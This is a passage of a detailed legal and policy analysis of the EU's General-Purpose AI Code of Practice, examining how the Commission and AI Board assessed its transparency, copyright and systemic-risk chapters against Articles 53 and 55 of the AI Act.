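The Board was better placed in 2026. It had set up a sub-group on transparency when the drafting started, and the AI Office asked member states to nominate ministry staff with expertise in the relevant article. The sub-group's first meeting was due on 23 October 2025, almost two months before the first draft (European Commission, 2025). In March 2026 the chairs presented the second draft to the full Board, and it already included comments that member states had submitted through the Board (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026).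 The day after the final text came out, the Board reviewed it in a full meeting (Digital Watch, *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*).

This last step is the clearest difference from 2025. National representatives could question the final text together, and they still had four weeks before their assessment came out. In July 2025 they held no such meeting after publication. The first review was therefore most visibly rushed in the Board's part, which matters because the Board was the only assessor from outside the Commission.

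Otherwise the Board's procedure looks the same. It also issued its 2026 assessment between meetings, on 11 June and 17 September. It therefore probably used a written procedure in both years, and the lack of a meeting in July 2025 does not in itself seem to be a sign of improvisation.

In both 2025 and 2026, the Commission also wrote its opinion before the Board issued its own. The gap in 2026 was one day. Both reviews ended before the amended Article 56(6) took effect on 27 July 2026. The new wording requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so in the next review of a general-purpose AI code the Commission will have to leave time for the Board to finish before writing its own conclusion.

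## What did the assessment find on documentation and copyright?

The Commission reached a single conclusion on Article 53, that the Code adequately covers it. But the Code treats the four duties in Article 53(1) unevenly. It provides a form that closely follows the Act's annexes for technical documentation and for information to companies that build on a model. It has five measures for the copyright policy, some of which depend on lists and protocols that others still had to produce. It has no measure for the fourth duty, the public summary of training content.

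### Technical documentation and who receives it

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires providers to keep documentation that they can give the authorities on request, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. Article 53(1)(b) requires a shorter package for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and Annex XII lists its contents. The Code covers both duties with one commitment and three measures, set out in full in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025).

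Measure 1.1 requires signatories to document all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the EU market, though they can keep it in another format. The Form has eight blocks, ranging from general facts such as the release date to the model's energy consumption. Many of the written entries have a recommended length, such as 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on the training process. These lengths add up to about 3,000 words, so the drafters evidently intended a summary for regulators rather than a full engineering record.

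Signatories also have to update the documentation when something relevant changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Article 56(2) had a slightly wider aim, that codes should cover keeping the information up to date as markets and technology develop. Even if a model stays the same, the tools people connect to it can change, and downstream providers may then need different information about it. The Transparency chapter covers this only in a recital, an introductory statement that commits signatories to nothing. In it, they recognise that they "may need to take into account" such developments. Assessors who compared the Code only with Article 53 had no reason to object to this.

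Under Measure 1.2, downstream providers get their part of the documentation without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, or to meet their own duties under the Act, the signatory must supply it within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, though it may protect its trade secrets. The AI Office gets information only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for what it strictly needs at the time.

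National authorities have to request documentation through the AI Office. Article 53(1)(a) names both as recipients, but the Code's drafters relied on Articles 75 and 88, under which national authorities ask the Office for help with general-purpose models. The arrangement therefore has a basis in the Act, but national authorities depend on the Office being willing to send a request.

The table shows how the Form divides some of the main items among the three groups.

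| Item on the Form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | The same range |
| Type, broad source and curation of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained the data and checked it for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
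| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | In days | A range, such as three to six months | No |
| Energy used for training | In megawatt-hours | The same figure | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Most of these differences come from the annexes. Annex XII does not mention energy, computation or checks for bias, so Article 53(1)(b) does not entitle downstream providers to that information. The treatment of the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size) is harder to explain this way. Annex XII lists the number and does not provide for ranges, but downstream providers learn only which of eight bands the model falls into, which is less than the annex asks for. The top band covers everything above one trillion, so two models could look the same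 on the Form even if one were ten times larger. The drafters presumably wanted to protect trade secrets, and a band may well be enough for a company choosing a model.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the quality of the records and protect them from unintended alteration, but leaves the technical standards to them.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission confirmed in its opinion that the Code addresses the documentation duties in both sections of Annex XI. Section 1 applies to every provider and corresponds to the Model Documentation Form in the Transparency chapter. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, and Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has committed itself to the Section 2 documentation but has to satisfy the AI Office on Section 1 by other means.

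### Energy use, from the annex to the finding

Annex XI requires a provider to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the provider doesn't know the figure, it may estimate consumption from the computing resources used.

The drafters split this item into training and inference, which is the running of the finished model. For training, a signatory reports the energy used in megawatt-hours and how it measured or estimated the figure. For inference, it reports the amount of computation needed for a test task instead, because energy use at this stage depends on more than the model itself, according to a footnote on the Form. The signatory also describes the task and the hardware, for example generating 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Since signatories choose their own tasks, their figures may not be comparable.

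The Form also lets a signatory enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the figure because a compute or hardware supplier has not provided critical information. The signatory must then disclose what kind of information it lacks. This could apply to a company that rents its chips from a cloud provider.

Reporting computation for inference is easy to defend, because the annex allows computing resources as a basis when the energy figure is unknown. The case for the "N/A" option is weaker, since a company that knows how much computation a training run took can usually make at least a rough estimate of the energy, and the annex appears to call for one.

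The Commission could have removed some of this uncertainty by setting measurement methods. Article 53(5) allows it to do so in a delegated act, a binding measure that supplements the law. The Form applies "in the absence of" such an act, so signatories describe their own methods.

The Commission found that the Code addresses Annex XI as a whole. The Code clearly covers energy, since the Form has entries for both training and inference. To judge whether those entries are sufficient, the assessors would have had to decide whether "N/A" with an explanation satisfies the annex. The finding does not settle this, so the AI Office could still tell a signatory that such an entry falls short of the Act.

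### The five copyright measures

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The most important part of that law here is the 2019 copyright directive's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Companies may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out by expressly reserving the right. A provider's policy must include a way to identify and respect these opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

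The drafters turned this duty into five measures, one fewer than in the previous version, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*. The chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains several firm commitments, but some passages only encourage signatories to act. Much of the rightsholders' criticism concerns those passages.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to write its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make particular people responsible for it. The Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary. Without one, authors cannot find out what a company has promised to do with their work. In its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (10 March 2026), the European Parliament welcomed the chapter's general direction, noted "remaining shortcomings" and urged signatories to adopt a public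 copyright policy. The Act requires providers to put a policy in place but not to publish it, so the assessors could not have found a gap in coverage here.

Measure 1.2 covers lawful access when companies crawl the web, or collect its pages automatically. Signatories commit not to get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent commercial infringers. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included this website in March 2025, and it was still only planned in the final text four months later.

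Measure 1.2 applies only to crawling by a company or on its behalf. A company that obtains a ready-made collection of pirated books has not broken this commitment, although it may well have broken copyright law. In its 2026 resolution, Parliament alleged that AI providers had used pirated sources to obtain works, and stressed that "lawful access" excludes pirated copies. The assessors could reply that the Act requires only a policy, and that general copyright law already deals with piracy. But how a company obtains its data is central to whether its policy can achieve compliance, and Measure 1.2 does not cover one of the main ways of obtaining it.

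Under Measure 1.3, on opt-outs, signatories commit to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file that website owners use to mark pages crawlers should not visit. They also commit to respect other machine-readable opt-out protocols, such as metadata attached to an image, if an international or European standards body has adopted them. Protocols without that approval also count if they are state-of-the-art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed on in discussions that the EU facilitates.

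This second commitment matters because robots.txt files are set per website, and photographers or composers whose work appears on other people's sites usually do not control them.

However, the EU had not agreed on any protocols when the Commission declared the Code adequate. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission was still consulting on them in December 2025. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026), a notice from an association of picture agencies, reports that the Commission held a workshop for rightsholders and technology companies on 2 June 2026. In August 2025, the commitment to protocols beyond robots.txt therefore covered only those that a standards body had adopted. Article 53(1)(c) contains no such waiting period, and its reference to state-of-the-art technologies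 suggests that providers should use whatever already works. The assessors accepted a promise to agree on the details later, although the duty began to apply the next day.

In its resolution, Parliament called current opt-out systems "often impractical" and asked the Commission to consider standard formats under a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission pointed to the commitments in Measure 1.3 and the talks on protocols, and said it was finishing a study on a register of opt-outs that would recognise works by digital fingerprints. The Commission thus acknowledged limitations in existing methods but did not say that the measure fell short of the Act.

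The measure also requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes, for instance through a web feed. If a signatory also runs a search engine, the Code encourages but does not require it to ensure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a site's place in search.

The measures on web crawling do not require signatories to check data they get from others. Measure 1.3 only leaves copyright law in place for content that third parties have scraped. A signatory could therefore run careful crawlers of its own and also train on a purchased dataset whose makers ignored every opt-out. This is probably the largest gap in the chapter, because the duty in the Act applies to a provider's whole copyright policy, whether the provider collects its data or buys it.

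Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough. The measure does not describe any safeguard or set an acceptable failure rate. When Parliament called for measures against infringing outputs, the Commission replied that it would launch a study of technologies to prevent, detect and remove them, and that the results would help to implement the Copyright chapter. Since the Commission still planned to study these technologies, the assessors could hardly have judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

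Measure 1.5 requires signatories to name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the Copyright chapter. They must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. The Transparency chapter sets a 14-day limit for answering downstream providers' requests, but there is no such limit for rightsholders' complaints. Parliament asked signatories for a "time-bound" mechanism with effective redress. Article 53(1)(c) does not mention complaints, so the drafters went beyond the wording of the Act here, although not as far as rightsholders wanted.

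Rightsholders also objected to the package as a whole. Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice obligations seem to favor platform providers* reports that CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, published a joint statement on 30 July 2025, two days before the finding, calling the result a betrayal of the AI Act's objectives. They mainly complained that the rules would not protect creators. An assessment of coverage could not have answered this complaint, because a text can address a duty and still do little for the people the duty is meant to protect.

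### Why the finding leaves copyright law untouched

The Commission judged the Copyright chapter only as a means of showing compliance with the AI Act, and its opinion does not change EU copyright law. According to the chapter's recitals, following the Code does not by itself mean that a company has complied with EU copyright law, which remains for national courts and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice to interpret. Signatories must also check their measures against each member state's version of the copyright rules before copying works there, or they may be liable.

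A newspaper might reserve its rights in a way that robots.txt does not express, such as in its terms of use. A signatory whose crawler obeys robots.txt and every agreed protocol would still meet its commitment under Measure 1.3. But if a court later found the newspaper's reservation valid, the signatory would have infringed copyright and could not use the Commission's opinion as a defence. Measure 1.3 itself preserves the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner".

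The reservation was legally necessary because the assessment under Article 56(6) covered only Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission cannot interpret a directive in a way that binds the courts. Some central questions were also open. In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the Commission described C-250/25, a case on the text and data mining exception, as pending before the Court of Justice. If the opinion had treated Measure 1.3 as a full account of opt-outs, the Court might have contradicted it.

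The Commission left copyright law itself aside, which makes its finding on point (c) weaker than its finding on documentation. An assessor can compare the Form with a list in an annex. But point (c) requires a policy "to comply with" copyright law, and it is hard to judge such a policy without some view of what that law demands. The Commission could therefore find that the Code had a suitable measure for each part of the duty, but not that a company following those measures would respect copyright. The publishers' association STM (2025) described the result in similarly narrow terms, as confirmation of a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act.

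### The training summary, which has no measure

The Code contains no commitment on the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that Article 53(1)(d) requires. A recital in the Copyright chapter describes the summary as complementary to that chapter's commitments. According to the Transparency chapter, the summary may draw on some of the same information as the Form.

The omission was deliberate from the beginning. Survey forms completed by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, show that the AI Office excluded Article 53(1)(d) from its surveys on the first two drafts (*First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey*, 2024; *Second Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey*, 2025). On 17 January 2025, the Office showed the working group on copyright its own approach to the template, in slides titled *Template for summary of training data*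 (2025). Participants could give feedback, but the chairs did not draft the rules.

Signatories tick categories of data source on the Form, such as web crawling or user data, and the definitions of these categories are in the template. The template came out in July, two weeks after the Form, so providers could not look up the definitions until then. The assessors had both documents by the time they finished.

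The Commission's conclusion covers Article 53 without an exception for point (d). This is justified because the Act has the AI Office provide the template and requires all providers to use it. If the Code had set its own level of detail, signatories could have faced two competing standards for the same document. By 1 August, the template also gave them a way to meet the duty, which they would have lacked if the review had ended a week and a half earlier.

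This explains why the Code could do without a measure, but does not show that the Code covers the duty. The legislators listed the summary's level of detail in Article 56(2) even though they gave the AI Office the task of writing the template, so they apparently thought a code could add something. For example, the Commission's notice accompanying the template recommends that providers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, about the use of their works from particular internet domains. A measure in the Code could have made that recommendation a commitment for signatories.

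Article 56(2) set only an aim, so the lack of a measure for point (d) did not make the Code unlawful. But the Commission slightly overstated its conclusion. A more accurate finding would have been that the Code covers points (a) to (c) and the AI Office's template supplies the method for point (d). The practical effect is small, because signatories and non-signatories must complete the same template. However, signing the Code cannot help a company demonstrate compliance with point (d). The Commission does not make this clear on its web page, which presents the Transparency and Copyright chapters as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with their Article 53 obligations in general.

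The separate route also kept the template out of the adequacy assessment. Article 56(6) required the AI Office and the Board to publish a judgement on codes of practice, and the template is not a code. No one had to assess publicly whether the template makes summaries "sufficiently detailed", the question rightsholders cared about most.

Creative-sector groups objected before the template for the training-data summary appeared. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) quoted a statement calling for creative sectors to be "formally and directly involved" in drafting it. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German group speaking for authors and artists, complained in *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025) that the documentation was limited to general information, such as whether data came from web crawling and whether it was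 text or images. That criticism applies more to the Model Documentation Form than to the summary, since the Form does use such broad categories. The group was right that the Code itself would not tell authors whose works a company had used.

Businesses, by contrast, worried about having to compile the summary. Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the template a centrepiece of the copyright rules and expected companies to find this a practical challenge.

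The template gives authors more information than the Form does. According to the Commission's 2026 reply, a summary should list all large public datasets, describe private ones, and name the provider's crawlers and when they collected data. It should also list the top 10% of domains the provider scraped or, for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. An author whose work appeared on a large news site can therefore learn that the site was a source, but not whether the provider used a particular article. A site outside the top 10% may not appear.

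Parliament wanted an itemised list of every protected work used in training, which the Act does not support. Recital 107, which the AI Office cited in its January 2025 slides, describes a summary that should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Parliament also asked the Commission to keep improving the summary template. The Commission replied that it would review it where necessary, based on practical experience and developments in the market and technology.

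## What did the assessment find on systemic risk?

The Commission briefly concluded that the Code adequately covers Article 55, as it did for Article 53. This judgement was harder to make because Article 55 has no annex listing what its duty to mitigate systemic risk requires, and it does not set a sufficient level of mitigation. The Code's Safety and Security chapter does not set one either. It prescribes a detailed procedure and lets each provider decide, within limits, how much risk is acceptable.

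### How the ten commitments match Article 55

In the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal reference under the heading of each commitment. All ten references include Article 55(1), but none cites any of its four points individually, so the table below matches commitments to points by content. Its last column draws on Digital Policy Alert's and CADE's summaries of the Commission's opinion.

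| Duty in Article 55(1) | Commitments | What a signatory undertakes | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Model evaluation | 3, with Appendix 3; results reported under 7 | Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art | The testing rules align with Article 55(1); evaluations must be reproducible and inform decisions on acceptable risk |
| (b) Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 | Identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, mitigate them, and assign responsibility for all this | The Code has detailed appendices on types of risk and on mitigation |
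| (c) Serious incidents | 9 | Send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Code addresses this duty |
| (d) Cybersecurity | 6, with Appendix 4 | Protect the model against specified kinds of attacker until its parameters are public or securely deleted | The Code addresses this duty |

Commitment 10, on record-keeping and public summaries, supports all four rows.

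The incident rules are the easiest to check. Article 55(1)(c) requires reporting "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 sets deadlines that run from the day a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An assessor could reasonably accept these deadlines even under a sufficiency test. Their weak point is the starting date, because a company that makes little effort to look for incidents will become aware of them late, although Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports.

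On cybersecurity, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The chapter requires this goal to cover at least insiders and a non-state group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must add any other attackers they expect, so the goal has to cover a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects one. Appendix 4 lists the protections, such as encrypting stored parameters and limiting who can reach them. A signatory that departs from one must achieve the same objective by other means.

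Commitment 6 exempts models weaker than a freely downloadable one. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, and it also requires providers to protect the model's physical infrastructure. The drafters presumably reasoned that a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free. This is a good argument about how much protection is "adequate", but the summaries of the opinion do not report whether the Commission considered it.

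A smaller question is whether the Code requires adversarial testing, as Article 55(1)(a) of the Act does. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission pointed to red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), adversarial testing and simulations. Measure 3.2 lists these only as examples of methods, alongside question sets and benchmarks. The binding rules are in Appendix 3, which requires signatories to test how well their safety mitigations hold up under attack, to a depth that depends on how far their decision to release the model relies on those mitigations. They must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the malicious users they are worried about could. These rules come close enough to the Act's wording that the Commission's finding on point (a) looks sound.

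### The cycle of assessment

Seven of the ten commitments serve point (b), and they form a single process. The Commission's remark that evaluations inform decisions on acceptable risk describes how this process is meant to work. Measure 1.2 divides it into four steps:

1. The signatory identifies the systemic risks that could stem from its model and develops scenarios of how each could cause harm.
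2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safety or security mitigations and goes back to the first step.

If a model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the company would describe how criminals might use it against a hospital network, test how far the model gets on similar tasks, and estimate how likely and how severe an attack would be. Measure 3.4 allows the estimate to be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. If the company judged the risk too high, it could train the model to refuse certain requests or limit access to vetted users. It would then have to repeat the assessment, because users may find ways around the new safeguards.

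A signatory must complete this full process before placing the model on the market. It must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or a serious incident has occurred. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Signatories do not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

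Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example after a certain amount of training. These tests matter because Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced by Springlex (2024), covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and they may be the only tests a signatory has done during development. They need not meet the quality rules of Appendix 3, but worrying results should lead the signatory to test more thoroughly or start the full process. The Code therefore covers the development phase, but much less rigorously than the release.

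### Which risks a provider must assess

The first step of the cycle decides which risks the other steps apply to. The Code has two routes into the process. Four "specified" risks are always in:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
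- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model serves to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory has to analyse these four even if it thinks its model poses little danger in one of them. To find other risks, the signatory follows Measure 2.1 and compiles a list of possible risks under five headings taken from the Act's definition of systemic risk, one of which is fundamental rights. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories must draw on, including discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment and child sexual abuse material. The signatory then keeps the risks that are systemic and may drop the rest.

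To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Fundamental-rights risks are most easily excluded under the first condition. For example, if an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants and it rates women lower than men, the provider could argue that this discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities, because much weaker models can do the same. The provider would then not have to develop a scenario, set a threshold or get an external evaluation for that risk.

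In its press release on the Code, as quoted by ASIS International, the Commission named "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as its leading examples of systemic risk. Yet none of the Code's four specified risks is about fundamental rights as such. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since its description mentions democratic processes and exploitation based on protected characteristics.

The Commission's answer seems to be in the Code's appendices. CADE reports that the Commission counted the "detailed appendices on risk typologies" among the Code's practical tools, and Digital Policy Alert says they guide the identification of systemic risks. Appendix 1 lists types, natures and sources of risk, much as codes were meant to do under Article 56(2), and quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk in full. On this view, the Code is as broad as the Act, and the list of four risks only adds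 a guaranteed minimum.

The defence is right about the text. The condition that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, not from the drafters, and a provider that wrongly drops a risk breaks Measure 2.1. The provider must also describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks, so the AI Office can question the result. The incident rules also cover harm to fundamental rights. If a model's involvement leads to an infringement of EU obligations that protect these rights, the signatory must report it within 15 days, whether or not it had identified the risk beforehand.

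But Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, and for fundamental rights the Code lets providers decide which possible risks to analyse, even though they have a strong interest in keeping the list short. The finding that the Code covers systemic risks is therefore secure for the four specified risks but weaker for fundamental rights, where the Code requires providers to look for risks but does not guarantee that they will analyse them.

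Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to the search for the opposite reason. It criticised the Code for tightening the duty to look for risks without a fixed list. It argued that fundamental-rights and societal risks are vaguely defined and that hardly any established methods exist for identifying and assessing them, which creates new legal uncertainty for European providers. The lack of methods is a real difficulty and probably explains why the drafters kept these risks off the compulsory list. It does not justify leaving them out altogether, because the Act itself includes fundamental rights.

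### Thresholds that providers set themselves

Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. A tier for cyber offence might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company without human help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For risks other than the four specified in the Code, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

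The signatory must justify why its tiers ensure risk is acceptable. It must also build in a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, a model can improve after testing, and safeguards can fail. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable.

The chapter does not set a capability level at which a signatory must stop, and nobody approves the tiers in advance. A signatory gives the AI Office the Safety and Security Framework containing its tiers within five business days of confirming the framework internally.

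Commentators disagreed about how specific the chapter is. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the Code, described it as turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that would probably make leading companies' practices safer. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* noted that the final text had cut detail on what risk frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles, which left "a lack of clarity". Both descriptions fit, because the Code is concrete about which steps a company takes and which documents it sends but vague about the level of risk at which it must withhold a model.

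The assessment found that signatories test their models and that these tests inform decisions about acceptable risk, according to summaries by Digital Policy Alert and CADE and Werner's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025). None of the three includes a finding on where the tiers should lie.

Whether the Code covers the duty to mitigate depends on what "appropriate" means in Measure 4.1, which requires "appropriate" tiers. If it means whatever the provider considers appropriate, the Code does not really cover the duty, because a company could always place its tiers above its own model and never have to mitigate anything. If it is an objective standard that the AI Office can apply even when the company disagrees, the Code covers the duty without giving a number, since the Act gives none either.

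The objective reading is better. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A recital adds that signatories should interpret every commitment and measure in light of that purpose. The Commission probably read the word this way too, since its conclusion would otherwise be hard to defend.

The objective reading still needs a standard to judge measures against, and much of that standard will come from the industry. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time, and a measure can be appropriate because it follows best practice. If every leading company chose lenient tiers, those tiers could come to look like best practice. But frameworks also have to be state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice.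 The AI Office could therefore argue against a lenient industry norm if someone has shown how to do better.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A company that releases a small or cheap version of an existing model may not need to examine it as closely as the original. Appendix 2 therefore allows a signatory to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This status applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological risks but not for cyber offence.

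The new model must meet three conditions. First, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the signatory knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. The signatory must also leave a margin for uncertainty and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

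A qualifying model gets four concessions:

- The signatory needs no independent external evaluators before release.
- It does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release.
- It need not publish a summary of the Model Report.
- If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can skip the six-monthly update to the AI Office.

The signatory still has to identify the risks, test the model, decide whether it is acceptable and file a Model Report. None of the four concessions removes anything that Article 55(1) expressly requires, so the Code's coverage of that Article is easier to defend here than for the thresholds. A lighter regime for models that add little risk also fits Article 56(2), which requires measures to be proportionate. The summaries of the opinion do not mention the concept, and the Commission may have seen no need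 to discuss a relief from duties that only the Code creates.

The choice of reference model is more open to question. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the Code's full process or if it was on the market before the Code came out. Providers of these older models do not have to comply with the Act until August 2027, as Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) points out. A signatory could therefore compare a new model with one that nobody has assessed under Article 55. The main protection is that a model cannot be a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, but this works only if someone has looked for such grounds.

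Small increases in capability could also add up. Appendix 2 allows a similarly safe model to become the reference for the next model once it has completed the process and the AI Office has received its report. If each generation were slightly more capable than the last, the fifth could be much more capable than the first without any outside evaluator having tested it or the three models in between. A careful provider would notice this, since it has to reassess the risks each time, but the appendix doesn't limit the total increase.

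If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market with the lighter checks during that time, unless the signatory finds that its risks are no longer acceptable.

### Independent external evaluation

The drafters considerably changed the rules on outside testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reported that the requirement survived later talk of dropping it.

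Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the signatory's own staff, to test a model. The evaluators cannot depend on the signatory financially or operationally. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time, and under the chapter 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, access includes a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because evaluators may not see what a model can do if it has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

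A signatory does not need outside evaluators for similarly safe or safer models. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not find any qualified ones. In the second case, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why the exception applied.

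The second exception gives providers some discretion, because the signatory writes the call and decides whether any applicant is qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so an unsuccessful search would often be genuine, and it would be hard for the AI Office to tell a genuine search from a perfunctory one. When evaluators do take part, the signatory must attach any available reports from them and explain whether and how their input affected its decision, but it can still release the model against their advice.

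These gaps matter little for coverage. Article 55(1)(a) requires model evaluation but does not specify who must carry it out, so a code without any outside testing could still have covered the duty. The summaries of the opinion accordingly mention evaluations in general and do not discuss the exceptions. But external evaluation also matters for point (b), although the Act's wording does not show this. When a provider sets its own threshold and runs its own tests, only outside evaluators check before release whether the model is actually below that threshold. They normally test the model's abilities, however, so they could find that a company had underestimated its model and still have no say in whether the threshold was too high.

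### A lenient threshold, fully documented

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a new model. For biological risks, it decides that the danger becomes unacceptable only if the model can lead a person with no scientific training through every stage of making a weapon. Its tests, which outside evaluators repeat, show that the model cannot do this but gives trained biologists substantial help with several of the hardest stages. The company concludes that the risk is acceptable and adds no safeguards. It puts all of this in its Model Report, including the results for trained biologists and a long justification of the threshold.

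On a formal reading, the company has followed the Code. Its tier describes a capability, is measurable and is above the model's current level. The company ran the tests, involved outsiders, made a decision using its own criteria and hid nothing.

The company's position is weaker if the Code is read in light of its purpose. Under Appendix 1.4, the risk includes a model significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Helping trained biologists could increase that impact, and the company's tier does not cover such help. In its justification, the company also has to show that the tier ensures an acceptable level of risk, which even a long explanation cannot do if it omits half of the described risk. The company has probably broken Measure 4.1 because its tier is not appropriate. Full documentation does not fix this, though it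 makes the problem easy for the AI Office to find.

Article 55 leads to a similar result more directly. The company met point (a) by evaluating the model properly, and the example does not involve incidents or cybersecurity. Under point (b), it assessed the risk but did nothing to mitigate a serious part of it. The duty to mitigate under the Act does not depend on a threshold chosen by the provider, so the AI Office could find a breach even if it accepted that the company had followed every step of the Code. Under the chapter's objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The company could not rely on the Commission's opinion either, because the Commission endorsed the method for deciding which risks are acceptable, not any particular decision.

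The AI Office would learn of all this late, and might not read the justification until the model was already in use. Signatories must submit the Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, and can delay it by up to 15 business days if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay.

The case would be much less clear if the company changed its threshold to cover trained biologists but tolerate a moderate amount of help. Experts disagree about how much help is too much, and other providers might have set similar thresholds. The AI Office would then have to argue from the Act's definition of systemic risk and from the state of the art, because neither the Code nor the opinion specifies a threshold to compare with the company's.

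## Was the assessment too deferential?

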